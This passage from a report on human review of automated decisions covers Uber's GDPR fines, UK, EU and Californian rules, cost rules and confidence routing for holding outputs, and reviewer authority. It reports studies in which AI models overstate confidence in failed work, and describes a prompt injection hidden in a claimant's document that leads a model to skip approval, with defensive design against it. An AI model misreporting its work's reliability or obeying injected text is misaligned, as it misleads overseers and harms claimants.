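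The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and the court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding all of it. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that it owed €584,000 in penalties that had built up at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023).

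However, the appeal court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises that reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a person's final decision. He prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not solely automated. On the Amsterdam court's reading, a meaningful review removes both the restriction on automation and a person's right to this explanation. The designer of a release gate should therefore decide separately what to tell the people whose cases pass through it.

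### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber for decisions in which it found no human involvement. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the case began in France in 2020, when a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands.

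The decision, dated 17 August 2026, imposed a fine of €824,990,000. The authority found that Uber's software had deactivated accounts automatically in two situations. When the software flagged possible fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them, it suspended the driver temporarily. When a driver's customer ratings were low, it suspended the driver temporarily, then permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

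Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said in its statement that drivers lost their income through Uber from one moment to the next. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes her as saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The authority dates the conduct to 2018 to 2022, but some reports give 2020 to 2022, including *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

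Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, the company said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. Gore-Langton paraphrases Uber as saying that it "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That would imply it once did, but a paraphrase is weak evidence against an express denial. Uber says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), and that its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions.

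Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes other years and all temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published its own total. Still, the argument has some force, because the GDPR makes the number of people affected a factor in setting a fine. The authority based the amount on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. Rijo calculates that the fine is about 1.85 per cent of that turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent.

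Reuters reported on 21 August that Uber would appeal. Rijo and Vimal (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*, wrote within days that it had already appealed. No court appears to have ruled on the fine by early October, so the findings are still only the regulator's and could change. Uber is also contesting earlier Dutch fines of €10 million and €290 million over drivers' data, according to ABC Color's *Países Bajos multa a Uber con 825 millones por violar los derechos* (2026).

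If the findings stand, they rule out a common design in which software blocks an account immediately and a person reviews it later. Uber may well be right that a person reviewed fraud cases before accounts were permanently closed, but the driver stopped earning as soon as the temporary block began. An organisation that treats such a block as only a holding measure should check who bears the cost while it lasts.

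The Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action for compensation. In a separate collective claim published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, WIE International alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. If the claim succeeded, the article would also cover decisions that software makes too often and too quickly for a person to review each one, and Uber would have to rely on an exception or change how it sets pay.

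### The UK's choice between review and safeguards

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles. Article 22A still covers decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, but it puts the test for human involvement into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The draft guidance described earlier sets out the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) criteria for meaningful involvement.

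The larger change is that an organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent before it automates most decisions. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Article 22C also requires safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decisions it has taken about them and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

This is why the employers in the ICO's recruitment report could let software reject applicants without a release gate, provided they gave the applicants these safeguards. Article 22C does not apply if a recruiter genuinely considers every application before the decision.

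There is a reasonable case for allowing this choice. The new rule lets organisations be open about automation, whereas the old one gave them a strong incentive to put a person in the process and call the review meaningful. A company making thousands of low-stakes decisions may also serve people better with a quick, well-staffed appeals team than with a tired reviewer. But the safeguards, like any appeal, help only the people who use them.

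Under Article 22B, an organisation may fully automate a significant decision that relies even partly on special category data, such as information on health, ethnicity or religion, in only two cases. Either the person has given explicit consent, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Many decisions on disability benefits would fall under this restriction. The article also bars full automation where the organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people.

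These rules may still change. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. The government also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will prepare. Courts must take such a code into account where relevant, but breaching it does not in itself make an organisation liable.

### The AI Act: a system that people can oversee

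The EU AI Act covers high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and dismissal, credit scoring, and public authorities' decisions to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

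The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it in its own work. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
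- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if the system may present a serious enough risk. A deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, although member states decide to what extent their own public bodies can be fined.

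The powers in Article 14 cover rejection and revision, and unlike those in Article 22, they include stopping the whole system. Neither article mentions escalation or generally requires a person to use these powers on each output before it takes effect. A deployer could satisfy Article 14 by letting decisions go out by default while a trained supervisor watches for problems, if that level of oversight suits the risk. Baum and Laux call this arrangement a switch.

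The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the law does impose a release gate. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

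The AI Act does not replace the GDPR, so an EU benefits office would have to comply with both. A supervisor who could override any draft might satisfy the AI Act, but if the supervisor only spot-checked the drafts, most decisions would still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. An official who judged every case carefully might satisfy Article 22, but the office could still fall short of the AI Act if the software's provider had never explained its limits.

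These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Article 22 already applies, so a European organisation that puts off its release gate until the AI Act applies may already be breaking the law.

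### California: an appeal for most, a clinician for patients

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision technology in 2025. They apply only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so they would not cover a public benefits office. The rules cover decisions to provide or deny loans, housing, education, work or healthcare, and decisions on pay. Businesses that already use the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

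The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. These requirements are similar to authority and competence in the European guidelines, but here they are part of the binding text. A manager who read only the score would not count as involved if other relevant information was available.

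A business without such a person must notify people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and generally let them opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who considers whatever they submit and has the authority to overturn the decision. It can also refuse an opt-out for some hiring, admissions, work allocation and pay decisions if the technology works for its purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. For many decisions, California therefore gives businesses much the same choice as the UK, between a reviewer beforehand and one afterwards.

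California has since gone further on dismissal with a September 2026 law against firing people by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. A ban on relying "solely" on software raises the same difficulty as Article 22, because an employer can always have someone sign off on the software's decision. SB 7 was meant to address this by requiring a human reviewer to gather other evidence, such as personnel files and supervisors' evaluations, when an employer relied mainly on a system's output to discipline or dismiss someone. Employers can check the enacted text for what the reviewer must do and when the law applies. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify another date.

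California's law on health insurers, SB 1120, is the strictest of these regimes. It forbids an AI system, algorithm or other software tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. The law does not forbid software from approving care, so an insurer can pay straightforward claims automatically and hold for human review only those it might refuse.

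SB 1120 came after the Cigna denials of 2022, but its requirement to consider each patient's history would rule out the batch signing that ProPublica reported. It also covers "other software tools", so an insurer would gain little by arguing, as Cigna did about PXDX, that its system is not an algorithm. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so an insurer could show doctors the records and still reward them for speed. The law also leaves out many patients, because federal law largely exempts self-funded employer health plans from state insurance rules.

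## Deciding which outputs to hold for a person

An organisation has to hold an output for a person when the law requires a person to make the decision. For any other type of output, it can hold all or some of the outputs, or release them all and monitor the results. To choose, it should first list its outputs, find when each one first affects somebody, and sort them by the harm an error would do. It should consider cost last, because if it starts with cost it will probably miss outputs that nobody thinks of as decisions.

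### Listing and sorting the outputs

The list of outputs should include everything the software sends or records, such as letters, scores, payment instructions and database changes. It should also include the software's ranking of cases, since a claim at the bottom of a queue may wait for weeks even though nobody has refused it.

Someone then has to trace each output to the point where it first affects a person. If a payment system suspends payments whenever a fraud score exceeds a certain value, a fraud investigator's review comes too late if it happens after the system has acted on the score.

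Severity should reflect the worst plausible result of an error rather than the usual one. Reversibility depends on whether a correction would put the person back where they were, not on whether the office can amend its records.

The person's ability to notice an error is easy to overlook. A claimant whose payment stops will notice, though they may not know that the decision is wrong. A claimant who receives £12 a week too little may never find out, because checking the amount requires knowing the formula. Someone who receives too much has even less reason to ask, and their debt grows every month. The EDPS adds that people do not always know that an automated system is making decisions about them. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that such decisions are correct.

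Suppose the software in the invented benefits office also scores claims for fraud, requests missing documents and sorts the post. The office might sort its outputs like this:

| Output in the invented office | First effect on a person | If it is wrong | Starting choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score that suspends payment | When the payment system reads the score | Income stops at once, and the claimant may not know why | Hold all |
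| Refusal or cut | When the letter goes out or the lower payment is made | Back payment restores the money but not a lost home | Hold all |
| Award, continuation or increase | When the letter goes out or the payment is made | The claimant may not notice the wrong amount, and an overpayment becomes a debt | Hold some, if the law allows |
| Request for a missing document | When the claimant receives it | The claimant wastes some time and can say so | Release and monitor, but hold any closure of the claim for lack of a reply |
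| Sorting of incoming post | When a letter waits with the wrong team | Staff notice and forward it | Release and monitor |

Monitoring alone is enough only if an error would be mild, easy to reverse and quickly noticed. If an error would be mild but hard to notice, the office should hold at least some outputs for review, because otherwise nobody may ever discover the error.

The same output can also be trivial for one person and serious for another. The ICO tells organisations to apply the legal safeguards to all their decisions unless they are confident they can accurately separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who will not. The same approach is sensible for holding outputs. An office that can't tell which claimants would lose their homes over a late payment should treat every late payment as serious.

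### Comparing the cost of holding and releasing

Review takes staff time and delays correct decisions, and reviewers sometimes change a correct draft to a wrong one. Holding a draft is worth these costs when

p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × M

The left side is the expected loss that review prevents. It is the chance that the draft is wrong (p), times the share of wrong drafts the reviewer catches (c), times the loss from releasing a wrong draft (L). The right side is the loss from the effort and delay of review (k), plus the expected loss from wrong changes. The expected loss from wrong changes is the chance that the draft is correct (1 − p), times the share of correct drafts the reviewer wrongly changes (f), times the loss from each such change (M).

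Suppose that in the invented benefits office, where 5 per cent of drafts are wrong, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong drafts but wrongly changes 2 per cent of the correct ones. Review and delay cost £10 per draft, and each wrong change costs £500.

| | Refusal or cut | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from releasing a wrong draft (L) | £2,000 | £200 |
| Expected loss prevented | 0.05 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £60 | 0.05 × 0.6 × £200 = £6 |
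| Expected cost of holding | £10 + 0.95 × 0.02 × £500 = £19.50 | £10 + 0.95 × 0.02 × £500 = £19.50 |
| Result on cost alone | Hold | Release |

With these figures, holding pays if a wrong draft would cost more than £650. Holding refusals pays even if only 2 per cent are wrong, or if the reviewer catches only one error in five. But if the reviewer approves everything, c is zero and the office spends £10 a draft for no benefit.

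L has to include the claimant's loss as well as the office's. A wrong refusal saves the office money unless the claimant appeals, so an office that considered only its own budget would have little reason to review refusals and would look mainly for overpayments.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) offers a related rule for AI agents, systems that act on their own. In its simplest form, an organisation should review every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review. For the invented office's awards, the expected harm is 5 per cent of £200, or £10, which equals the cost of a review, so this rule favours neither review nor release. The fuller rule above favours release because it accounts for the reviewer missing some errors and introducing others.

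Darapaneni and colleagues also consider errors that spread. An agent that misreads one web page can place many bad orders before anyone looks, whereas a clerk who misread it might place only one. In their model, when harm per action is 80 per cent of the review cost and errors spread moderately, the cheapest policy is to review about 92 per cent of actions, whereas under the simple rule none would be reviewed. The invented office could have the same problem if its software copied a wrong income figure from one award into every later renewal. The model is conceptual, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet estimated its parameters.

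### Why the cost rule does not settle the matter

The invented office can release its 280 awards a day unread only where the law allows it to automate them, although on cost alone it would release them all that way. Awards, like refusals, are legally significant decisions, and the ICO treats the amount as significant too, because it can determine whether someone can afford their rent.

An average loss can also hide severe ones. Suppose that of every 100 wrong awards in the invented office, 98 cost £100 each and two cost £5,100 each, because a large overpayment builds up and the claimant falls into serious debt. The average is still £200, so under the rule the office would release the drafts. But the office makes 14 wrong awards a day, or 3,500 over 250 working days, and 70 of them would cause the severe loss. If the office can recognise the type of award that causes it, perhaps one with a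 large back payment, it should apply the rule to that type separately. At £5,100 per wrong award, holding a draft prevents an expected loss of £153, so the office should hold drafts of that type.

The rule also has no term for a legal right. A person may be entitled to have someone consider their circumstances even when doing so costs more than it saves. Darapaneni and colleagues treat this right as a fixed limit, so decisions with legal effect go to a person whatever the cost. That is stricter than the law in many places, but they are right to apply the limit before the calculation, because a right that disappeared whenever review became expensive would offer no real protection.

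If losses are measured in pounds, the rule favours reviewing the case of a claimant who is owed £150 a week over that of one who is owed £15, even though the £15 may matter more to the person who needs it. An office can correct for this by giving more weight to losses suffered by people with little income, but someone has to choose the weight and defend it.

The rule is still useful for deciding where to add review once the organisation has met its legal duties. It also makes people state their assumptions. For example, a manager who wants to release awards without anyone reading them has to say how often the awards are wrong and what happens to the claimant when they are.

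### Routing by the software's confidence

An organisation that holds only some outputs needs a way to choose them. One common method uses a *confidence score*, an estimate of how likely an output is to be right. The organisation sets a threshold, releases outputs that score at or above it, and sends the rest to a reviewer. A higher threshold generally makes the released outputs more accurate but gives reviewers more to read.

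Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested this with a small language model that answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of which required finding the answer in a passage. It got 81 per cent right. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether each answer was correct. When they set the threshold so that 95 per cent of the released answers were right, 62 per cent of all answers passed. Of those held for review, 43 per cent were wrong, compared with 19 per cent overall, so a reviewer would find more than twice as many errors as in a random sample of the same size. But about one in six of the wrong answers still passed.

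A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the outputs are right, so that about 60 per cent of the answers scored 0.6 are correct. To be useful for routing, the score must also tend to be lower for wrong drafts than for right ones. If the software in the invented office scored every draft 0.95, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 95 per cent of the drafts are correct, but the office couldn't use the scores to find the 20 wrong drafts among the 400.

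When Alves and Vermeersch asked a model to state its confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 7 percentage points, against 22 for their classifier. But the model's stated scores clustered so closely that no threshold could produce a released group that was 90 per cent accurate, while the classifier could release 85.5 per cent of the answers at that level. A standard statistical adjustment then reduced the classifier's gap to under 1 point, but no such adjustment can improve how a score ranks the answers.

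Thresholds can also stop working when the cases change. Alves and Vermeersch tested the classifier on six sets of questions that it had not trained on. Even after they chose a new threshold for those questions, only 20.7 per cent of answers could pass at 95 per cent accuracy. They tested only one small model, and both researchers work for an AI company. But an office would be wise to expect something similar when a benefit rule changes or a new group of people starts to claim.

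Some systems use two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes software that compares pairs of records, accepts confident matches, rejects clear non-matches and sends uncertain pairs to a person. This is suitable for finding duplicate addresses, but if an office used it to decide claims, the people the software was most certain about refusing would get no human review, like the red candidates in the ICO's recruitment example.

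### How well calibrated language models are

Recent studies mostly find that language models are overconfident, though how much varies with the model and the task. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, at 0.105. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, behind models from the previous generation.

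The gap between predicted and actual success seems to be larger for longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then asked another copy of each model to judge the finished work. The copies predicted average success rates of 61 to 77 per cent, but the actual rates were 22 to 35 per cent. Across all the methods they tried, 62 per cent of the predictions for failed tasks put the probability of success at 0.7 or higher. An organisation that accepted work at that threshold would have let most of the failures through.

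Asking the copies to look for bugs before they gave a score reduced the overconfidence. It may also have helped two of the models separate good work from bad, although the sample was too small to be sure. For the third, it only lowered all the scores by about the same amount.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100 per cent. In one group of 123 such answers, its confidence averaged 98.5 per cent, but only 82.9 per cent of the answers were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence scores more widely. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a version of GPT-5.6 Sol 100 unsolved problems in geometry. On average it put its chance of success at about 62 per cent, but it solved about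 10 per cent of them. It tended to give higher scores to the problems it solved, so the scores still carried some information.

Calibration shows signs of improving. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a ranking of models on very hard academic questions, showed calibration errors above 80 per cent when it began. Six of the seven models now at the top have a listed error, ranging from 20 to 51 per cent. The test probably exaggerates overconfidence, because its questions were selected from those that earlier models got wrong. None of these studies used benefit decisions, so an office has to measure calibration on its own cases.

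The cost rule shows how accurate the scores would need to be. With the invented office's figures, holding a refusal is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 1.7 per cent, so the office could release a refusal only if it was actually at least 98.3 per cent likely to be correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence in the group of 123 answers was just above that level, but 17 per cent of them were wrong, about ten times the limit. For awards, the limit is a 15 per cent chance of error, so a moderately reliable score might be good enough.

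### Why confident errors pass

A confidence score usually reflects how well an output fits the information the system has. If that information is wrong, a bad decision can fit it perfectly. If a claimant's file contains a stranger's earnings, the system may recommend cutting their benefit with a high confidence score, because every figure in the file supports the cut. A score would not have stopped Robodebt either, because the software did the averaging correctly and the rule itself was wrong. Errors like these can affect hundreds of people in the same way, and all of their cases may score highly.

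The EDPS rejects the assumption that automated systems will hand unusual cases to a person. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way for it to stop. In the EDPS's welfare example, the system should alert a human operator when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or when there are signs of undocumented hardship. An office can write such triggers as fixed rules that hold a case whatever score the system gives it.

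A single threshold can also affect groups of people differently. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent three commercial systems 1,000 short requests, each in 51 languages, and set the confidence threshold at 0.9. OpenAI's system correctly interpreted a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but only the English version passed, because its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. Among requests that the systems interpreted correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average.

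In a benefits office, a gap like this would make some claimants wait longer for a correct award because of the language they wrote in. English speakers would be worse off with refusals, since more of their refusals would go out without a reviewer reading them. On one system, a standard measure of calibration error did not show the gap. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of requests that pass in each language. Translating the requests into English first nearly closed the gap at that threshold, but an office would then also have to check the translations.

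### Holding by type, by confidence or at random

An office can also hold every output of a certain type, such as all refusals. This rule is easy to explain and check, and it does not depend on the software's ratings of its own outputs. But reviewers have to read many correct drafts to find a few wrong ones.

Random sampling gives every draft of a given type the same chance of review, so it can find errors in drafts that the software gave high confidence scores. The selection has to be random because reviewers who pick their own sample may avoid long or difficult files. However, sampling directly protects only the few people whose drafts are selected.

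Suppose the invented office's confidence score is fairly good, so the 40 lowest-scoring of each day's 120 refusals and cuts include four of the six wrong ones. The reviewer still catches 60 per cent of the errors in the decisions they read.

| Drafts held each day | Wrong drafts among them | Caught on average | Wrong decisions sent out in 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 6 | 3.6 | 600 |
| The 40 with the lowest confidence | 4 | 2.4 | 900 |
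| 40 at random | 2 | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |

Choosing by confidence catches twice as many errors as choosing at random for the same amount of reading. But two of the 80 drafts that pass (2.5 per cent) are still wrong, and holding a refusal is worth the cost once the error rate reaches 1.7 per cent. Even on cost alone, the office should therefore read those 80 as well. This assumes the reviewer would be just as careful with three times as many files, which may not be true.

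The methods work better together. *RadAnnotate* (2026), a study of software that labels findings in radiology reports, showed that different categories of finding needed different thresholds and that no threshold gave acceptable results for one category. An organisation should set a threshold for each type of decision and hold every decision of that type for a person if no threshold works. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another. If the system fails the test, the organisation must not loosen the threshold to make it pass.

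Alves and Vermeersch advise reviewing some high-confidence answers too, because this can show that the cases have changed and provide new examples for retraining. But sampling is slow to find rare faults. If a fault affected one award in 1,000, the invented office would send out a faulty award about every four working days, but a 10 per cent sample would include one only about every seven weeks. After a change to the software or the benefit rules, the office should sample more heavily for a time, or hold everything until it knows the new error rate.

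The hypothetical office should hold all 120 refusals and cuts for review. If the law allows it to automate awards, it could hold those with large back payments, conflicting income records or low confidence scores, plus a random 10 per cent of the rest. Claimants whose awards are sent without review should still get the legal safeguards, including a simple way to ask a person to check the amount.

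## Giving the reviewer the power to stop an output

Holding the day's 120 refusals and cuts protects claimants only if the reviewer can stop a wrong one from going out. The reviewer needs three kinds of authority to do that. *Technical authority* is a hold that only the reviewer can lift. *Formal authority* is a written right to refuse release without asking anyone's permission first. *Practical authority* is the freedom to use that right without risking a penalty, missing a quota or having to argue with a manager who wants the queue cleared.

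### Why one kind of authority is not enough

The clerk described earlier had the technical means to stop a draft, a working "reject" button, but not the formal right, because using the button required a manager's consent. Such a clerk can at most delay one. The manager, who is responsible for the backlog and has not read the file, decides whether the draft goes out.

A written right to reject an output is of little use unless the draft is also held until the reviewer approves it, because the payment system can otherwise act on the draft whatever the reviewer decides. A manager who tolerates rejections helps even less if the reviewer has neither the written right nor the hold, because the reviewer's influence lasts only until that manager changes jobs.

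Formal and practical authority may not be enough if reviewers can't find and use the means of stopping a system in time. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots command their aircraft, so they had both kinds of authority, and no one had a stronger motive to correct the error. But Boeing had given them little information about the software and inadequate training, so they hesitated or struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

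Practical authority is the easiest to take away, because a manager can do it without changing the software or the rules. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), describes an imaginary firm that assesses claims for insurers and tells its assessors that decisions should not favour the policyholder too often. The assessors can still approve any claim, but each approval now counts against them. A European Commission experiment, described two sections below, suggests that some staff may follow company interests even without such an instruction.

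The ICO's AI audit guidance page, *Human review*, expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior managers. It also asks organisations to show reviewers' reporting lines in job descriptions and the organisation's structure. In the invented office, this would mean that reviewers do not report to the person whose bonus depends on how many decisions go out. A manager who overrules a reviewer should have to release the draft under their own name, so the record shows who made the decision.

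### Building the technical hold

In the invented office, a draft that cuts someone's payment could pass through the hold like this:

1. The AI system saves the draft with the status "pending". The payment and letter systems act only on decisions marked "released", so the claimant's payment continues at the old rate.
2. The AI system uses an account that can write and edit drafts but cannot change their status. Only reviewers' accounts can do that.
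3. A reviewer opens the file and releases, revises, rejects or escalates the draft. The system records who acted, when, why and on which version.
4. The release covers that version only. If anyone, or any program, later changes the amount, the status returns to "pending".
5. If nobody acts, the draft stays where it is. A time limit, which the next section covers, may pass the case to someone else, but it never releases the draft.

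The separate accounts in the second step matter most when the drafting system is a language model. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend strictly separating generating an action from authorising it, so that the model may propose a decision but a control outside the model has to permit it. If the model had full access and were only instructed to wait for approval, that instruction would be the only thing holding the draft. Many AI systems do not reliably distinguish instructions from the material they are processing, so a sentence hidden in a claimant's uploaded document could lead the model to ignore the instruction to wait, an attack known as prompt injection. If the model's account has no permission to release, the attack may still corrupt the draft, but the draft remains on hold.

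Kasneci and Kasneci also want systems to *fail closed*, meaning they refuse to act when it is unclear whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it. The same principle applies to breakdowns, so if the review screen in the invented office crashes, no letters should go out until it works again.

Whom failing closed harms depends on the type of draft. Claimants keep their money while a cut is on hold, but they have nothing to live on while a first award is on hold. The office therefore needs another way to pay people when the gate is down. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as manual processing, for when the service fails or reviewers find a fault that casts doubt on the whole system.

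The most common weakness is probably a route, built for a good reason, that bypasses the gate. The office might have a tool for uploading hundreds of payment changes at the end of the month, or an administrator's account that can set any status. Another program might read pending drafts and treat a proposed cut as a sign of fraud, so the draft affects the claimant without anyone releasing it. To find these routes, the office should list every account and program that can send a letter or change a payment, and check how each one detects that a decision has been released. The list should also include any button that releases all 120 drafts at once, because it would satisfy the software's rule that a reviewer must act while still allowing the kind of batch signing reported at Cigna.

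Some emergencies justify bypassing the reviewer, for example when a family needs a payment the same evening. The office can allow this for payments, with a named person responsible for each bypass and a check the next day. Emergencies rarely require an office to cut someone's payments before a reviewer can look at the file.

### Poland's job centres, 2014 to 2019

Job-centre staff in Poland had a working override for the software that classified unemployed people, and the formal right to use it, but they hardly ever did. The labour ministry introduced the software in 2014 to sort people into three groups, called profiles, by their supposed employment potential. It applied fixed rules and used no machine learning.

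Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the software in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. It scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and an adviser entered the other 16 during an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the third, roughly a third of the total, could not use the regular programmes, and few job centres ran the special ones meant for them. Nobody could appeal against their profile, so the adviser was the only person who could correct a mistake.

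Advisers could change the profile the software had assigned. According to ministry figures, they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Nearly half of the advisers (49.3 per cent) had used the option at least once, so many of them evidently knew how to use it. Later figures show a higher correction rate, but it was still below 4 per cent, so almost everyone kept the profile the software had assigned.

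Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the reluctance partly to the paperwork. Advisers had to type a justification only if they changed a profile. This took time, and the ministry could inspect what they wrote. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes of profile. *Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will* makes the general point that an institution can make it harder to depart from a machine's recommendation by shifting the burden of justification.

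Advisers also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per adviser, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less, which allows at most 15 seconds for each of the adviser's 16 questions. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article written as the government prepared to abolish the system, adds that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

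The low override rate is unlikely to mean that the software was usually right, although the figures alone cannot rule this out because nobody seems to have measured how many profiles were wrong. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. The ministry had tuned the scoring formula to put set shares of people into each profile, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. Poland's national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it openly, and that some worked around it instead.

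AlgorithmWatch reports that practice varied with the culture of the local office. In many offices the computer's answer was in effect the decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment. The offices used the same software under the same law, which suggests that local management and working conditions caused much of the variation.

Profiling ended because of a legal challenge. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data the system could use, and the government moved to scrap it by December 2019.

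At the Polish rate, the reviewer in the invented office would change fewer than one of the 120 refusals and cuts a day. Six of the 120 are wrong, so even if every change were justified, more than five wrong decisions would still go out each day. The office could avoid the Polish mistake by requiring the same short note whether the reviewer releases or rejects a draft. This would slow approvals, which managers may resist, but it would remove the incentive to agree with the software.

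### nH Predict and the predicted length of a stay

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, alleges a more direct form of pressure. The company runs Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older Americans within the federal Medicare programme. Many members need care in a nursing facility after they leave hospital, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, uses an AI tool called nH Predict to forecast how long they will need it.

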